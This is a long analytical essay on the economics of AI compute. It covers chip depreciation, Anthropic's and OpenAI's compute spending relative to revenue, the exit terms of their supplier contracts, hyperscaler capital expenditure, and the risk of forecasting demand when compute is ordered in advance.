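So far, customers have used AI chips soon after delivery, whereas most fibre had never carried traffic. But much of the computing capacity under contract has not been built yet, and the chip shortage of early 2026 is weak evidence about demand in 2029. Some of the companies building that capacity have borrowed heavily.

The comparison with fibre fails most clearly on how long the equipment keeps its value. Doms gives a standard formula for what it costs to own a piece of equipment for a year:

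yearly cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation − change in price)

If computing per dollar improves by 49% a year and sellers pass on the gain, equivalent new chips get 33% cheaper each year. At an interest rate of 10%, owning a chip then costs 43% of its price in the first year, even if the chip loses no value from ageing itself. Leaving chips idle for later use, as carriers did with fibre, would therefore be very expensive. Old chips also cost more to run because they use more power for the same computing.

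A surplus of chips would hurt their owners quickly, but it might clear sooner than the surplus of fibre did. Spending after 2000 offers some support for this. US business spending on computers, which were getting about 14% cheaper each year, fell by 23% in 2001. By Doms' figures, it was 4% above its end-2000 level by the end of 2003, while spending on communications equipment was still 18% below its own end-2000 level. Communications companies had also overbuilt more, so the shorter life of computers explains only part of the difference.

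Data centre buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so they are more like fibre. After a bust, new owners could buy them cheaply and fill them with newer chips, which would lower the cost of the next round of computing.

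## Are compute bills shrinking relative to the buyers' revenue?

The telecommunications carriers got into trouble because their sales grew too slowly for the networks they had built. So far, Anthropic's sales have grown faster than its compute bill, which fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 57% in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's bill seems to have risen from about 120% of revenue to about 140%. Anthropic's ratio also rose in the third quarter of 2026, and both companies have signed contracts that will raise their bills sharply from 2027.

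### Anthropic's bill since 2023

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43bn | Under $0.1bn | Over 400% |
| 2024 | About $2.4bn | About $0.4bn | Roughly 600% |
| 2025 | $7.33bn | $4.59bn | 160% |
| January–September 2026 | $18.8bn | $33.2bn | 57% |

The 2023 compute figure is Epoch AI's, and the 2026 row comes from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended prospectus. The 2024 figures are calculated backwards from a Reuters report, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Leaked* (2026), that compute spending tripled in 2025 while revenue grew 12-fold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given higher revenue figures of $100 million for 2023, $1 billion for 2024 and $9–10 billion for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really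 understand the risks"* (2026). Those appear to be year-end run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), which exceed the year's actual revenue when a company is growing fast.

The quarterly figures show when the ratio changed. Some of them are differences between two published totals. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) gives the revenue and compute share for early 2025.

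| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Compute as a share of revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38bn | $0.94bn | 251% | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79bn | $1.39bn | 176% | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | $2.05bn | 148% | $0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04bn | $2.95bn | 145% | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.39bn | 72% | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.56bn | 48% | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | 58% | $1.72 |

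The bill rose every quarter, so its share of revenue could fall only because revenue rose faster:

new ratio = old ratio × growth of compute ÷ growth of revenue

Compute spending was 172% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. In the same months of 2026, compute spending was 4.3 times as high and revenue 13 times as high, which works out to 57% of revenue (172% × 4.3 ÷ 13). Most of the drop came in the two quarters between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, when revenue grew 5.7-fold and compute spending 1.9-fold.

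Part of that improvement cannot happen again. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, total compute spending fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. By Tom's Hardware's figures, the cost of serving paying customers fell from 88% of revenue to 15%, and all other compute, mostly research and training, fell from 113% to 40%. Even if serving had cost nothing in the first half of 2026, the total would still have been 40%. Any further large fall has to come from research compute growing more slowly than revenue, and competition between developers makes that hard.

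Anthropic's accounting also lowers the ratio somewhat. Almost half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from sales through the clouds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic records these resellers' cut as a sales and marketing expense instead of subtracting it from revenue. Sales and marketing expenses were 19% of revenue in that period, up from 10% a year earlier. Subtracting all of them from revenue would raise the ratio from 55% to 68% for the first half of 2026, and from 201% to 223% for the first half of 2025. The true correction is smaller because some of those expenses are for Anthropic's own marketing.

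### The third quarter of 2026

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% and its compute bill by 78%. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of extra compute spending.

Anthropic mainly blames the rise in its compute spending relative to revenue on the high price of the quarter's $5 billion of short-term compute, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The filing does not give the premium over multi-year contracts, but a premium of about 50% would explain the whole rise. To keep the ratio at the second quarter's 48%, Anthropic would have had to spend $8.15 billion, or $1.7 billion less than it did. A 50% premium would account for about $1.7 billion of the $5 billion spent on short-term compute.

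A premium of that size is plausible. The podcaster Dwarkesh calculated in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026) that Google pays SpaceX roughly twice the spot price for 110,000 Nvidia chips, because a developer needs large, secure blocks of capacity that the spot market does not offer. But Anthropic probably also paid for some short-term capacity in the second quarter. If so, the premium explains less of the change.

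Anthropic's price cuts played a smaller part. Sacra reports that the company estimated the cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third. Without those cuts, the ratio would have been 56% instead of 58%.

Dwarkesh expects the price of compute to matter more over time. If a developer's revenue grows tenfold in a year while its compute grows threefold, its profit margin must rise, compute must become more expensive, or it must use a larger share of its compute to serve customers. Anthropic's margins have already risen a long way, and developers want to keep compute for research, which leaves a higher price for compute. He estimates that a chip able to do the work of a human software engineer would be worth over $250,000 a year in rent at current salaries, or 15 times the spot price. Chip owners would then collect much of the revenue from better models, and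 the compute bill would rise as a share of revenue even if the amount of computing did not. Competition among chip owners would limit this, as would any fall in the value of software work once AI can do it cheaply.

### The delay between ordering and paying

Anthropic links the rise in its revenue per compute dollar to capacity it bought 12–18 months ahead. The compute it pays for in a given quarter therefore depends mostly on what it expected a year or more earlier.

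Suppose that a company with $10 billion of revenue expects to reach $40 billion next year and wants compute to cost half of that. It orders $20 billion of compute. By the time the capacity arrives, the order is fixed but revenue could be anything:

| Actual growth in revenue | Revenue next year | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $100bn | 20% |
| 4-fold, as expected | $40bn | 50% |
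| 2-fold | $20bn | 100% |
| None | $10bn | 200% |

The company made the same decision in all four cases, so a low ratio of compute spending to revenue can mean that revenue beat the forecast, not that compute has become a minor expense. This is roughly what happened at Anthropic in early 2026. Its second-quarter compute bill of $5.6 billion was about half of that quarter's revenue but seven times its revenue in the same quarter of 2025.

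Leases and loans further delay payment. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). By May 2026 annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, and Anthropic had yet to pay for most of the capacity. Lenders are financing the TPU chips in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, and Anthropic repays them through five years of rent. In some of the data centres, rent starts only when the developer delivers each building. Anthropic will therefore record the purchase, which was more than five times its annualised revenue when announced, in much smaller yearly amounts.

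The ratio of compute spending to revenue does not fall indefinitely when revenue beats the forecast. A company that has ordered too little compute must turn customers away or buy more at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

When growth slows, the delay between ordering compute and receiving it hurts the buyer. Much of the capacity that arrives in 2027 will reflect orders from 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was growing by 47–144% a quarter. Amodei has said that if he ordered $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027 and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He has also said that being wrong by a single year about when demand arrives would be enough to bankrupt it.

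Future ratios may also be harder to compare with past ones. Anthropic plans to buy more chips itself and install them in rented data centres. It could spend a lot of cash on them up front but charge it against profit over several years, so the yearly expense would understate what the company had paid.

### OpenAI

Anthropic's compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, Epoch AI found in November. For Anthropic, the comparison runs from $433 million in 2023 to close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, which is that quarter's spending times four. Those two points alone imply growth by a factor of 4.2 a year. OpenAI's rate matches its yearly totals:

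| Year | Compute spending | Revenue | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5–7bn | – | – |
| 2025 | $15–17bn | $13.1bn | 115–130% |
| 2026 | About $50bn (planned) | About $35bn (expected) | About 140% |

The lower figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Epoch AI (2025), which reported that OpenAI's cloud bill would exceed $15 billion in 2025, about three times the 2024 bill. The upper figure for 2025 is a third of the 2026 plan. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, as reported in the press, are consistent with both 2025 figures. They show total costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

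The 2026 revenue figure is OpenAI's forecast to investors, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). It fits the run rates that others have reported. OpenAI's run rate passed $25 billion by February and $40 billion by August, when You and Bye (2026) noted in *An update on AI’s most important number* that it had tripled in a year.

Growth has since stopped, at least for now. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, The Wall Street Journal reported in early December in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The shortfall implies a target of about $62 billion. The Journal's sources mostly blamed a weak reception for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. Investors took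 the news as a warning about the whole industry, and shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, fell by as much as 10% in Tokyo, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

Two months of flat revenue after one disappointing model are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, particularly since revenue had surged after GPT-6 came out in September. Businesses also shift some of their spending between the two companies. On OpenRouter, OpenAI's share of business spending on the two rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s.

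OpenAI's $50 billion revenue run rate is its pace at the end of the year, while its $50 billion compute plan is a total for the whole year, so the two can't be compared directly. If compute spending tripled smoothly over the year, its annual pace by December would be about $82 billion, or 165% of the revenue run rate.

The two companies' combined compute spending has still fallen relative to their revenue. It was about 130% of revenue in 2025 and will be 92% in 2026 if Anthropic's fourth quarter merely repeats its third and OpenAI meets its spending plan and expected revenue. Anthropic accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

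### The bill under contract

So far these ratios cover only compute that the companies have already received or will receive in 2026. As of its 2 November filing, Anthropic had committed to spend $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Sacra, slightly less than in the update a week later. That is 1.8 times its third-quarter spending at an annual rate. Whether that is a larger or smaller share of revenue depends on how fast revenue grows from the third quarter's $17 billion:

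| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, year to September 2027 | Committed spending as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68bn | 103% |
| 10% | $87bn | 81% |
| 25% | $122bn | 57% |
| 47% (as in Q3 2026) | $195bn | 36% |

Revenue has to grow by about 25% a quarter to keep the ratio at its third-quarter level. Anthropic has recently been growing about that fast. Sacra estimates that its run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, or 23% in three months. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) gives a similar October figure of $81 billion.

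Of the 85,000 companies whose payments the finance firm Ramp tracks, 45% pay for Anthropic's services, barely more than in July. But customers who bought from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much in total a year later. Further growth at that pace would probably require new products as successful as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

The committed sum is also a minimum, because Anthropic expects to keep increasing its use of short-term compute beyond what it has already signed for.

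The bill gets larger once the big contracts are running at full capacity. At the $103 billion a year that Tom's Hardware estimated for the five largest, the revenue that Anthropic would need is that payment divided by the ratio it wants to keep:

$103bn ÷ 0.55 = $187bn

That is about four times Anthropic's annualized revenue of $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and 2.3 times October's run rate. Returning to the second quarter's ratio of 48% would take $215 billion in revenue. The estimate spreads most of the payments evenly, though actual payments will start lower and rise. It also leaves out interest and all the smaller contracts. But $37 billion of the $103 billion is for the SpaceX contract, which is the easiest for Anthropic to leave. Without it, the revenue needed to keep the ratio at 55% falls to about $120 billion.

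Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) likewise concludes that Anthropic must reach hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its spending.

Anthropic could pay for its compute with much slower revenue growth than it would need to keep compute from taking a larger share of revenue. Understanding AI reports a calculation by the research group Exponential View that Anthropic's revenue needs to grow by only about 2% a month through 2030 to cover its costs. Starting from $81 billion a year, that growth would bring in a total of about $590 billion by the end of 2030, compared with about $447.5 billion of compute spending under contract for the same period as of 2 November. Anthropic could pay its suppliers, but compute would take 76% of revenue, up from 57% in the first nine months of 2026, even though annual sales would have more than doubled.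 If sales and marketing kept taking 19%, about 5% would be left for all other costs and profit.

OpenAI has promised its suppliers more than $730 billion, over 14 times its annualised revenue, according to AktienCheck's *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz*. That multiple overstates the problem because it compares several years of payments with one year of revenue. Over terms of five to eight years, the payments would average $91–146 billion a year, or roughly two to three times current revenue. The Journal puts the commitments at about $750 billion by the end of the decade. If all of that fell due in the four years from 2027, it would average almost $190 billion a year. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year from 2027, which is more than OpenAI's current annualised revenue.

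OpenAI has told investors that it expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027. At that level, payments of $91–146 billion would be 87–139% of revenue, no worse than in 2026. But to earn that much, its run rate would have to average more than double November's over the year.

### The suppliers' cash

Companies that rent out computing must buy chips and buildings before they collect any rent, so financial strain appears in their accounts first. The usual comparison for hyperscalers, the largest data centre operators, is capital expenditure against operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests any. Epoch AI fitted growth curves to the quarterly accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their combined capital expenditure grew by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. If those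 trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or between the second and fourth quarters depending on the start date used for the cash flow trend.

It happened faster than the trends implied at two of the five companies:

| Company | When Epoch AI's trends crossed | Spending above cash flow by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Yes |
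| Amazon | Mid-2026 | Yes |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | Yes |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | No |

Alphabet, Google's parent, spent more than its operating cash flow for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to Understanding AI. The shortfall in the third quarter was about 92 billion Swedish kronor (roughly $9 billion), according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026). Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 30% in the year to March, but the cash left after capital expenditure had already shrunk from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion (The Next Web, 2026).

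Purchases of computing infrastructure are growing relative to the economy. In the third quarter of 2026 the five companies' capital expenditure was $230 billion, 118% more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months it equalled 2.3% of US GDP, up from 1.33% in 2025, although the companies spent some of the money abroad.

All five companies remained profitable in Epoch AI's analysis because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip or building over its useful life. But they can no longer fund the whole build-out from their own operations, so they are turning to debt, new shares and large leases, according to FactSet (2026). This makes further spending depend more on what lenders and shareholders think of AI.

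Capital expenditure is falling relative to AI revenue. Exponential View estimates that industry-wide AI revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October, 4.2 times as much as a year earlier. The five companies' annualized capital expenditure was about 5.1 times AI revenue in the autumn of 2025 and 2.7 times in the autumn of 2026. These multiples are rough because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI, and an industry-wide revenue total may count the same dollar twice, once when a customer pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays its cloud supplier.

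## Can buyers cut what they have agreed to buy?

Anthropic must pay for about two-thirds of the computing in its main contracts even if it stops using it. The rest either depends on suppliers delivering as promised or comes from SpaceX, whose contract Anthropic can end at short notice from early 2027. Nobody can make the same estimate for OpenAI, because its contracts are private. Buyers have dropped several purchases since 2024, but usually before they had signed a firm contract or after one had expired. Some of these buyers bought the same computing elsewhere.

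### Anthropic's exit terms

Tom's Hardware checked each contract in the prospectus to see when Anthropic can stop paying. A material breach is a serious failure by the supplier to do what it promised.

| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2bn | Only on a default |
| Google | At least $121bn | Only if Google leaves a material breach unfixed |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | Only if Amazon leaves a material breach unfixed |
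| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | After an unfixed breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | After an unfixed breach or missed targets for delivery or availability |
| Lambda | $41.3bn | After an unfixed breach or missed delivery dates; either side can end $34.9bn of it if Lambda does not secure its site in time |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

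These contracts add up to $644 billion. The first four account for $437 billion, or 68%, and Anthropic owes that money almost whatever happens. Nscale and Lambda together make up 13%, and SpaceX 19%. The first four contracts' share drops to about 54% if the total also includes the AMD deal and the extra TPU chips, which have no fixed price.

Reuters got a higher figure from the September draft of the prospectus, where about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK. Everything except SpaceX makes up 81% of the total above, so Reuters probably counted contracts like Nscale's as firm. Neither estimate covers Anthropic's data centre leases, some of which run to 2045.

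The SpaceX contract has only a 19% share, but it makes up over a third of what the five largest contracts will cost each year. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay SpaceX at most about $22 billion between December 2026 and the end of June 2027, and nothing after that. SpaceX has the same right to end the contract, and could use it if another customer offered more.

Contracts that depend on delivery can shrink without any decision by the buyer. Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. The main site for that contract, in West Virginia, has had construction delays and protests by residents, according to The Insider's *Microsoft отказалась от сделки на десятки миллиардов долларов*. If Nscale misses its targets, Anthropic may be able to leave the contract, but it would have to find the capacity elsewhere.

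Cheaper computing would not reduce the firm part much, because Anthropic's minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are sums of money.

A firm contract still depends on the buyer's ability to pay. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. That would cover the next year's commitments of about $70 billion with no revenue, but not the following year's as well if they are anywhere near the $117 billion average for 2027–2030. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, its suppliers would have to choose between renegotiating and trying to collect from a company that could not pay. Amazon, Google and Nvidia would have an extra reason to renegotiate because they also own shares in Anthropic, as *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (Phillips, 2026) points out.

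Much less is known about OpenAI's terms. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, and Sam Altman has said the sale will not happen this year. The company has not published the minimums or exit rights in its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which make up most of its $730 billion. Any estimate of how much of that sum is firm would be a guess.

### What buyers have cut so far

| Date | Buyer | What it cut | Status at the time | Main reason |
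|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 to early 2025 | Microsoft | New leases, 2 GW of planned leases and 1.5 GW of its own construction | Letters of intent and internal plans | Less need for computing |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Spending plan to 2030, from $1.4tn to about $600bn | Mostly plans | Worried investors |
| Apr 2026 | OpenAI | British data centre project (paused) | Not public | Energy cost and regulation |
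| Apr 2026 | OpenAI | About half of a 230 MW site in Norway | Never agreed | Cheaper through Microsoft |
| Oct 2026 | Microsoft | 50 MW in Essex, England | Signed | No grid power until the 2030s |
| Nov 2026 | Microsoft | Expansion in Texas | Option | Not reported |
| Nov 2026 | Microsoft | Rental from Oracle | Expired | Older chips |

The last two dates are when the press reported the decisions, which Microsoft had made months before.

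No buyer in these cases is known to have abandoned capacity that a supplier was ready to deliver under a firm contract. Essex comes closest, but the supplier there could not get power. Buyers may have renegotiated other contracts privately, so this list probably understates how much they can change their commitments.

**OpenAI's spending plan.** In November 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how a company with $13 billion of revenue could make $1.4 trillion of spending commitments. By February, OpenAI was telling investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in* attributes the change to investors' unease. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* cites an analyst who thought the company had learned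 that the market did not appreciate reckless spending.

OpenAI seems to have cut mainly plans rather than signed contracts. Its signed contracts were already worth $610 billion in November 2025, less than half of the $1.4 trillion, and they have grown since. It is also not clear that OpenAI wanted less computing. In April, it told investors that it was planning for 30 GW by 2030, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If its capacity grew by the same percentage each year, it would use about 51 gigawatt-years over those five years, which would cost roughly $680 billion at Oracle's price.

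OpenAI raised the lower target within months. In April it was reported to have missed internal revenue targets, which raised doubts about whether it could support its spending (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*). By July it had raised its projection to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A company presentation from the same month put the figure at about $856 billion for 2026–2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). That would be a 43% increase in five months, though Stan cautions that the presentation also counts infrastructure, which the February target may have left out.

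OpenAI had planned to buy about half of the capacity at a data centre near Narvik, Norway, directly from Nscale, but the two could not agree on terms. Microsoft took the capacity, and OpenAI will rent it from Microsoft under their existing $250 billion contract, which OpenAI says is cheaper, Techzine reports. The switch need not change the amount of computing OpenAI buys. A buyer that has already promised one supplier a large sum has good reason to place new orders there, so a large contract can lead it to cancel smaller ones.

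OpenAI had put its British project on hold a week earlier, apparently because of high energy costs and unfavourable regulation. Those reasons are specific to the location, but Techzine also sees both decisions as signs that OpenAI has become more careful with money.

**Microsoft and Oracle.** In 2023, Microsoft agreed to rent computing from Oracle for an AI version of its Bing search engine. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026), Microsoft has let the contract lapse and spent recent months turning off the capacity, which used older Nvidia chips and no longer met its specifications. The size of the deal was never published.

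Microsoft wanted newer chips rather than less computing. Its commitments to rent from specialist cloud companies rose from $60 billion to $80 billion over the past year, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей*. Other customers still want the old chips. Oracle said in September that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips for 20% more than the original price.

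Microsoft is becoming a more demanding customer, though. It has tightened its oversight of projects run by Nscale, Nebius and IREN because of delays and rising costs. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*, IREN had to postpone delivery of capacity worth over $4 billion in annual revenue, from December to early 2027, after Microsoft asked for changes to its network design.

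The Essex data center in Microsoft's deal with Nscale was meant to open in early 2027 with about 23,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, but the local grid company reportedly cannot supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. The Insider puts the deal at $3 billion.

The Texas decision is larger and harder to interpret. Microsoft declined an option to more than double its contract with Nscale there, which would have cost tens of billions of dollars. The original contract continues, as Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Rejects Texas Expansion Option* (2026) reports. Without a stated reason, the decision could reflect weaker demand or the same frustration with suppliers.

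Microsoft's retreat is the clearest case of a buyer wanting less computing. At its peak, it accounted for over 60% of new leases by the largest data centre operators, but it stopped signing new ones in mid-2024. SemiAnalysis blamed weak demand for Microsoft's own AI products and the end of its exclusive partnership with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*. Because Microsoft was building some of the capacity itself, it could freeze 1.5 GW without a supplier's permission. OpenAI owned no data centres as of March 2026, so it could not cut its spending that way.

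When one buyer cancels, the industry's spending falls only if no other buyer takes the capacity, and during the shortage of 2026 another buyer usually took it. Total purchases kept rising after Microsoft's retreat because OpenAI moved its orders to Oracle and CoreWeave. In Texas, Nscale is already talking to other possible tenants.

Local opposition could reduce purchases even when buyers want more. It disrupted at least 45 US data centre projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, by one research group's count. After November's midterm elections, OpenAI's head of global affairs said that some of its projects might be late, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that the company has discussed revising its expected capacity for 2027.

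### Ordering a year or two ahead

Firm contracts are dangerous for an AI developer mainly because it has to sign them before it knows what it will need. Dario Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February that reserving and building a data centre takes a year or two. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. Another two years of that would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but growth of "only" fivefold would bring it to $250 billion. The error compounds with the delay:

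order ÷ what the company needs = (expected growth ÷ actual growth)^(years of delay)

With Amodei's numbers, that is (10 ÷ 5)², so the company would have ordered four times as much compute as it needed. If it could order one year ahead, it would have ordered twice as much as it needed. Amodei also pointed out that buying $1 trillion of compute a year on five-year terms is a $5 trillion purchase. He said he was therefore planning for revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepted that Anthropic might not be able to serve everyone if demand grew faster.

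As a smaller example, suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion a year and must now order the compute it will use in two years. In a simplified model Amodei gave on the podcast, each dollar spent on serving customers brings in $3, and half of all compute goes to research. The developer orders $100 billion of compute a year for five years, which is about right if its revenue doubles each year.

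| | Revenue grows 1.5-fold a year | Demand grows 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue if it can serve everyone | $90bn | $360bn |
| Compute needed to serve everyone | $30bn | $120bn |
| Compute ordered | $100bn | $100bn |
| Actual revenue, with at least half of compute kept for research | $90bn | $150bn |
| Left after paying for compute | −$10bn | $50bn |
| Sales it has to turn away | None | $210bn |

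With slow growth, the developer loses $10 billion before paying its staff, and it owes another $100 billion the next year. It could survive that with savings and growing revenue, but if revenue stayed at $90 billion, it would lose $50 billion over the five years. A right to cancel a fifth of its order, about SpaceX's share of Anthropic's contracts, would let the developer cut its yearly bill to $80 billion and turn the $10 billion loss into a $10 billion surplus.

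If growth is fast, the developer makes a profit but misses most of its possible sales. It could take compute away from research, at the risk of falling behind, or buy more at short notice. The compute to serve the other $210 billion of demand would cost $70 billion at contract prices. At a 50% premium it would cost $105 billion, which would still leave $105 billion of the added revenue. Ordering too little therefore costs less than ordering too much as long as someone has spare capacity to sell, but $70 billion worth may not be available.

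This is why Amodei attributes profit partly to forecasting error. A developer that underestimates demand makes a profit but runs short of compute for research, while overestimating demand leaves it with plenty of research compute and a loss. His assumptions are only illustrative, and Anthropic's sales were much more profitable than the model implies. In the first half of 2026, the company earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent serving customers.

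Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, describes the same problem. "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business", he said in an interview that Phillips quotes, and a company that buys too little cannot serve its customers or stay at the frontier. He spends 30–40% of his time on compute decisions. Small differences in weekly growth make the forecast very uncertain. Revenue that grows 3% a week multiplies by 10 in eighteen months, while at 4% a week it multiplies by 21.

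Rao's approach is to negotiate flexibility into every contract and to add short-term deals on top of long-term ones, according to Invest Like the Best's *The Cone of Uncertainty* (2026). The prospectus offers more support for the short-term deals than for the flexibility. Anthropic can move its work between several kinds of chips, which helps it use whatever it has bought, but it still owes most of the money.

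Dwarkesh Patel argued on the podcast that Anthropic was too cautious, because anyone who expects AI as capable as "a country of geniuses" within one to three years should order far more compute. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* agrees that Anthropic's purchases don't fully reflect its optimism, but considers some caution necessary because a company growing tenfold a year fails if it overextends.

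OpenAI argued that it had a commercial advantage over Anthropic in an April memo to investors titled "Compute is the ballgame", which Kim reviewed in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 3–4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7–8 GW by the end of 2027, and said that its own capacity was well ahead and that its lead was growing. It argued that more compute would let it serve hundreds of millions of people and avoid passing the cost of a shortage on to customers. OpenAI was trying to impress investors, but Kim agreed with its argument and noted that Claude often became unusable because demand was too high.

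OpenAI was right that Anthropic had ordered too little compute. Anthropic named its purchases of short-term compute in the third quarter as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The mistake was not very costly, though. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter. The sales it had to turn away may have cost it more, but nobody has estimated how much.

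The smaller order also did not stop Anthropic from overtaking OpenAI. In October Anthropic's revenue was running at about $80 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $50 billion. OpenAI's revenue has recently been flat, so it now faces the slow growth in the example, and its largest contract is due to start in 2027. Anthropic has become much less cautious. Its minimum purchase commitments rose almost sixfold in the first nine months of 2026, so a sales slowdown would hurt it far more now than when Amodei gave his warning.

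## How large could purchases be by 2030, and what would make them shrink?

Contracts commit AI companies to a minimum level of purchases for the next few years but don't limit how much more they can buy. A rough Epoch AI estimate puts worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres at $1 trillion in 2027. If the amount of computing that companies buy each year keeps growing by a factor of 2.5, spending would approach $5 trillion by 2030. If growth slowed to 49% a year, the rate at which chips improve, spending would stay at $1 trillion, and if growth were slower than that, spending would fall.

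### The room left to grow

OpenAI ended 2023 with 0.2 GW of data centre capacity, 2024 with 0.6 GW and 2025 with 1.9 GW. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so the company's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. The world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025.

Josh You argues in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that this difference cannot last. OpenAI and Anthropic outgrow the market by taking a larger share of it, and You put their combined share at 15–20% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published more detailed estimates in September that fit this range:

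| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world compute in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25–2.19M | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01–2.55M | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84–1.72M | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61–1.64M | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62M | 0.55–0.70M | 4% |
| All five | 6.13M | – | 38% |

The shares are based on the assumption that 16 million H100-equivalents were running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but operators need time to install them. If installation takes six months instead of three, only about 12 million were running and the five developers had half of them. Much of the rest probably served smaller developers, recommendation systems and AI for images, biology and robotics.

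The time until two companies would need all the world's compute depends on how much faster than the market they grow:

years = ln(1 ÷ share) ÷ ln(their growth ÷ world growth)

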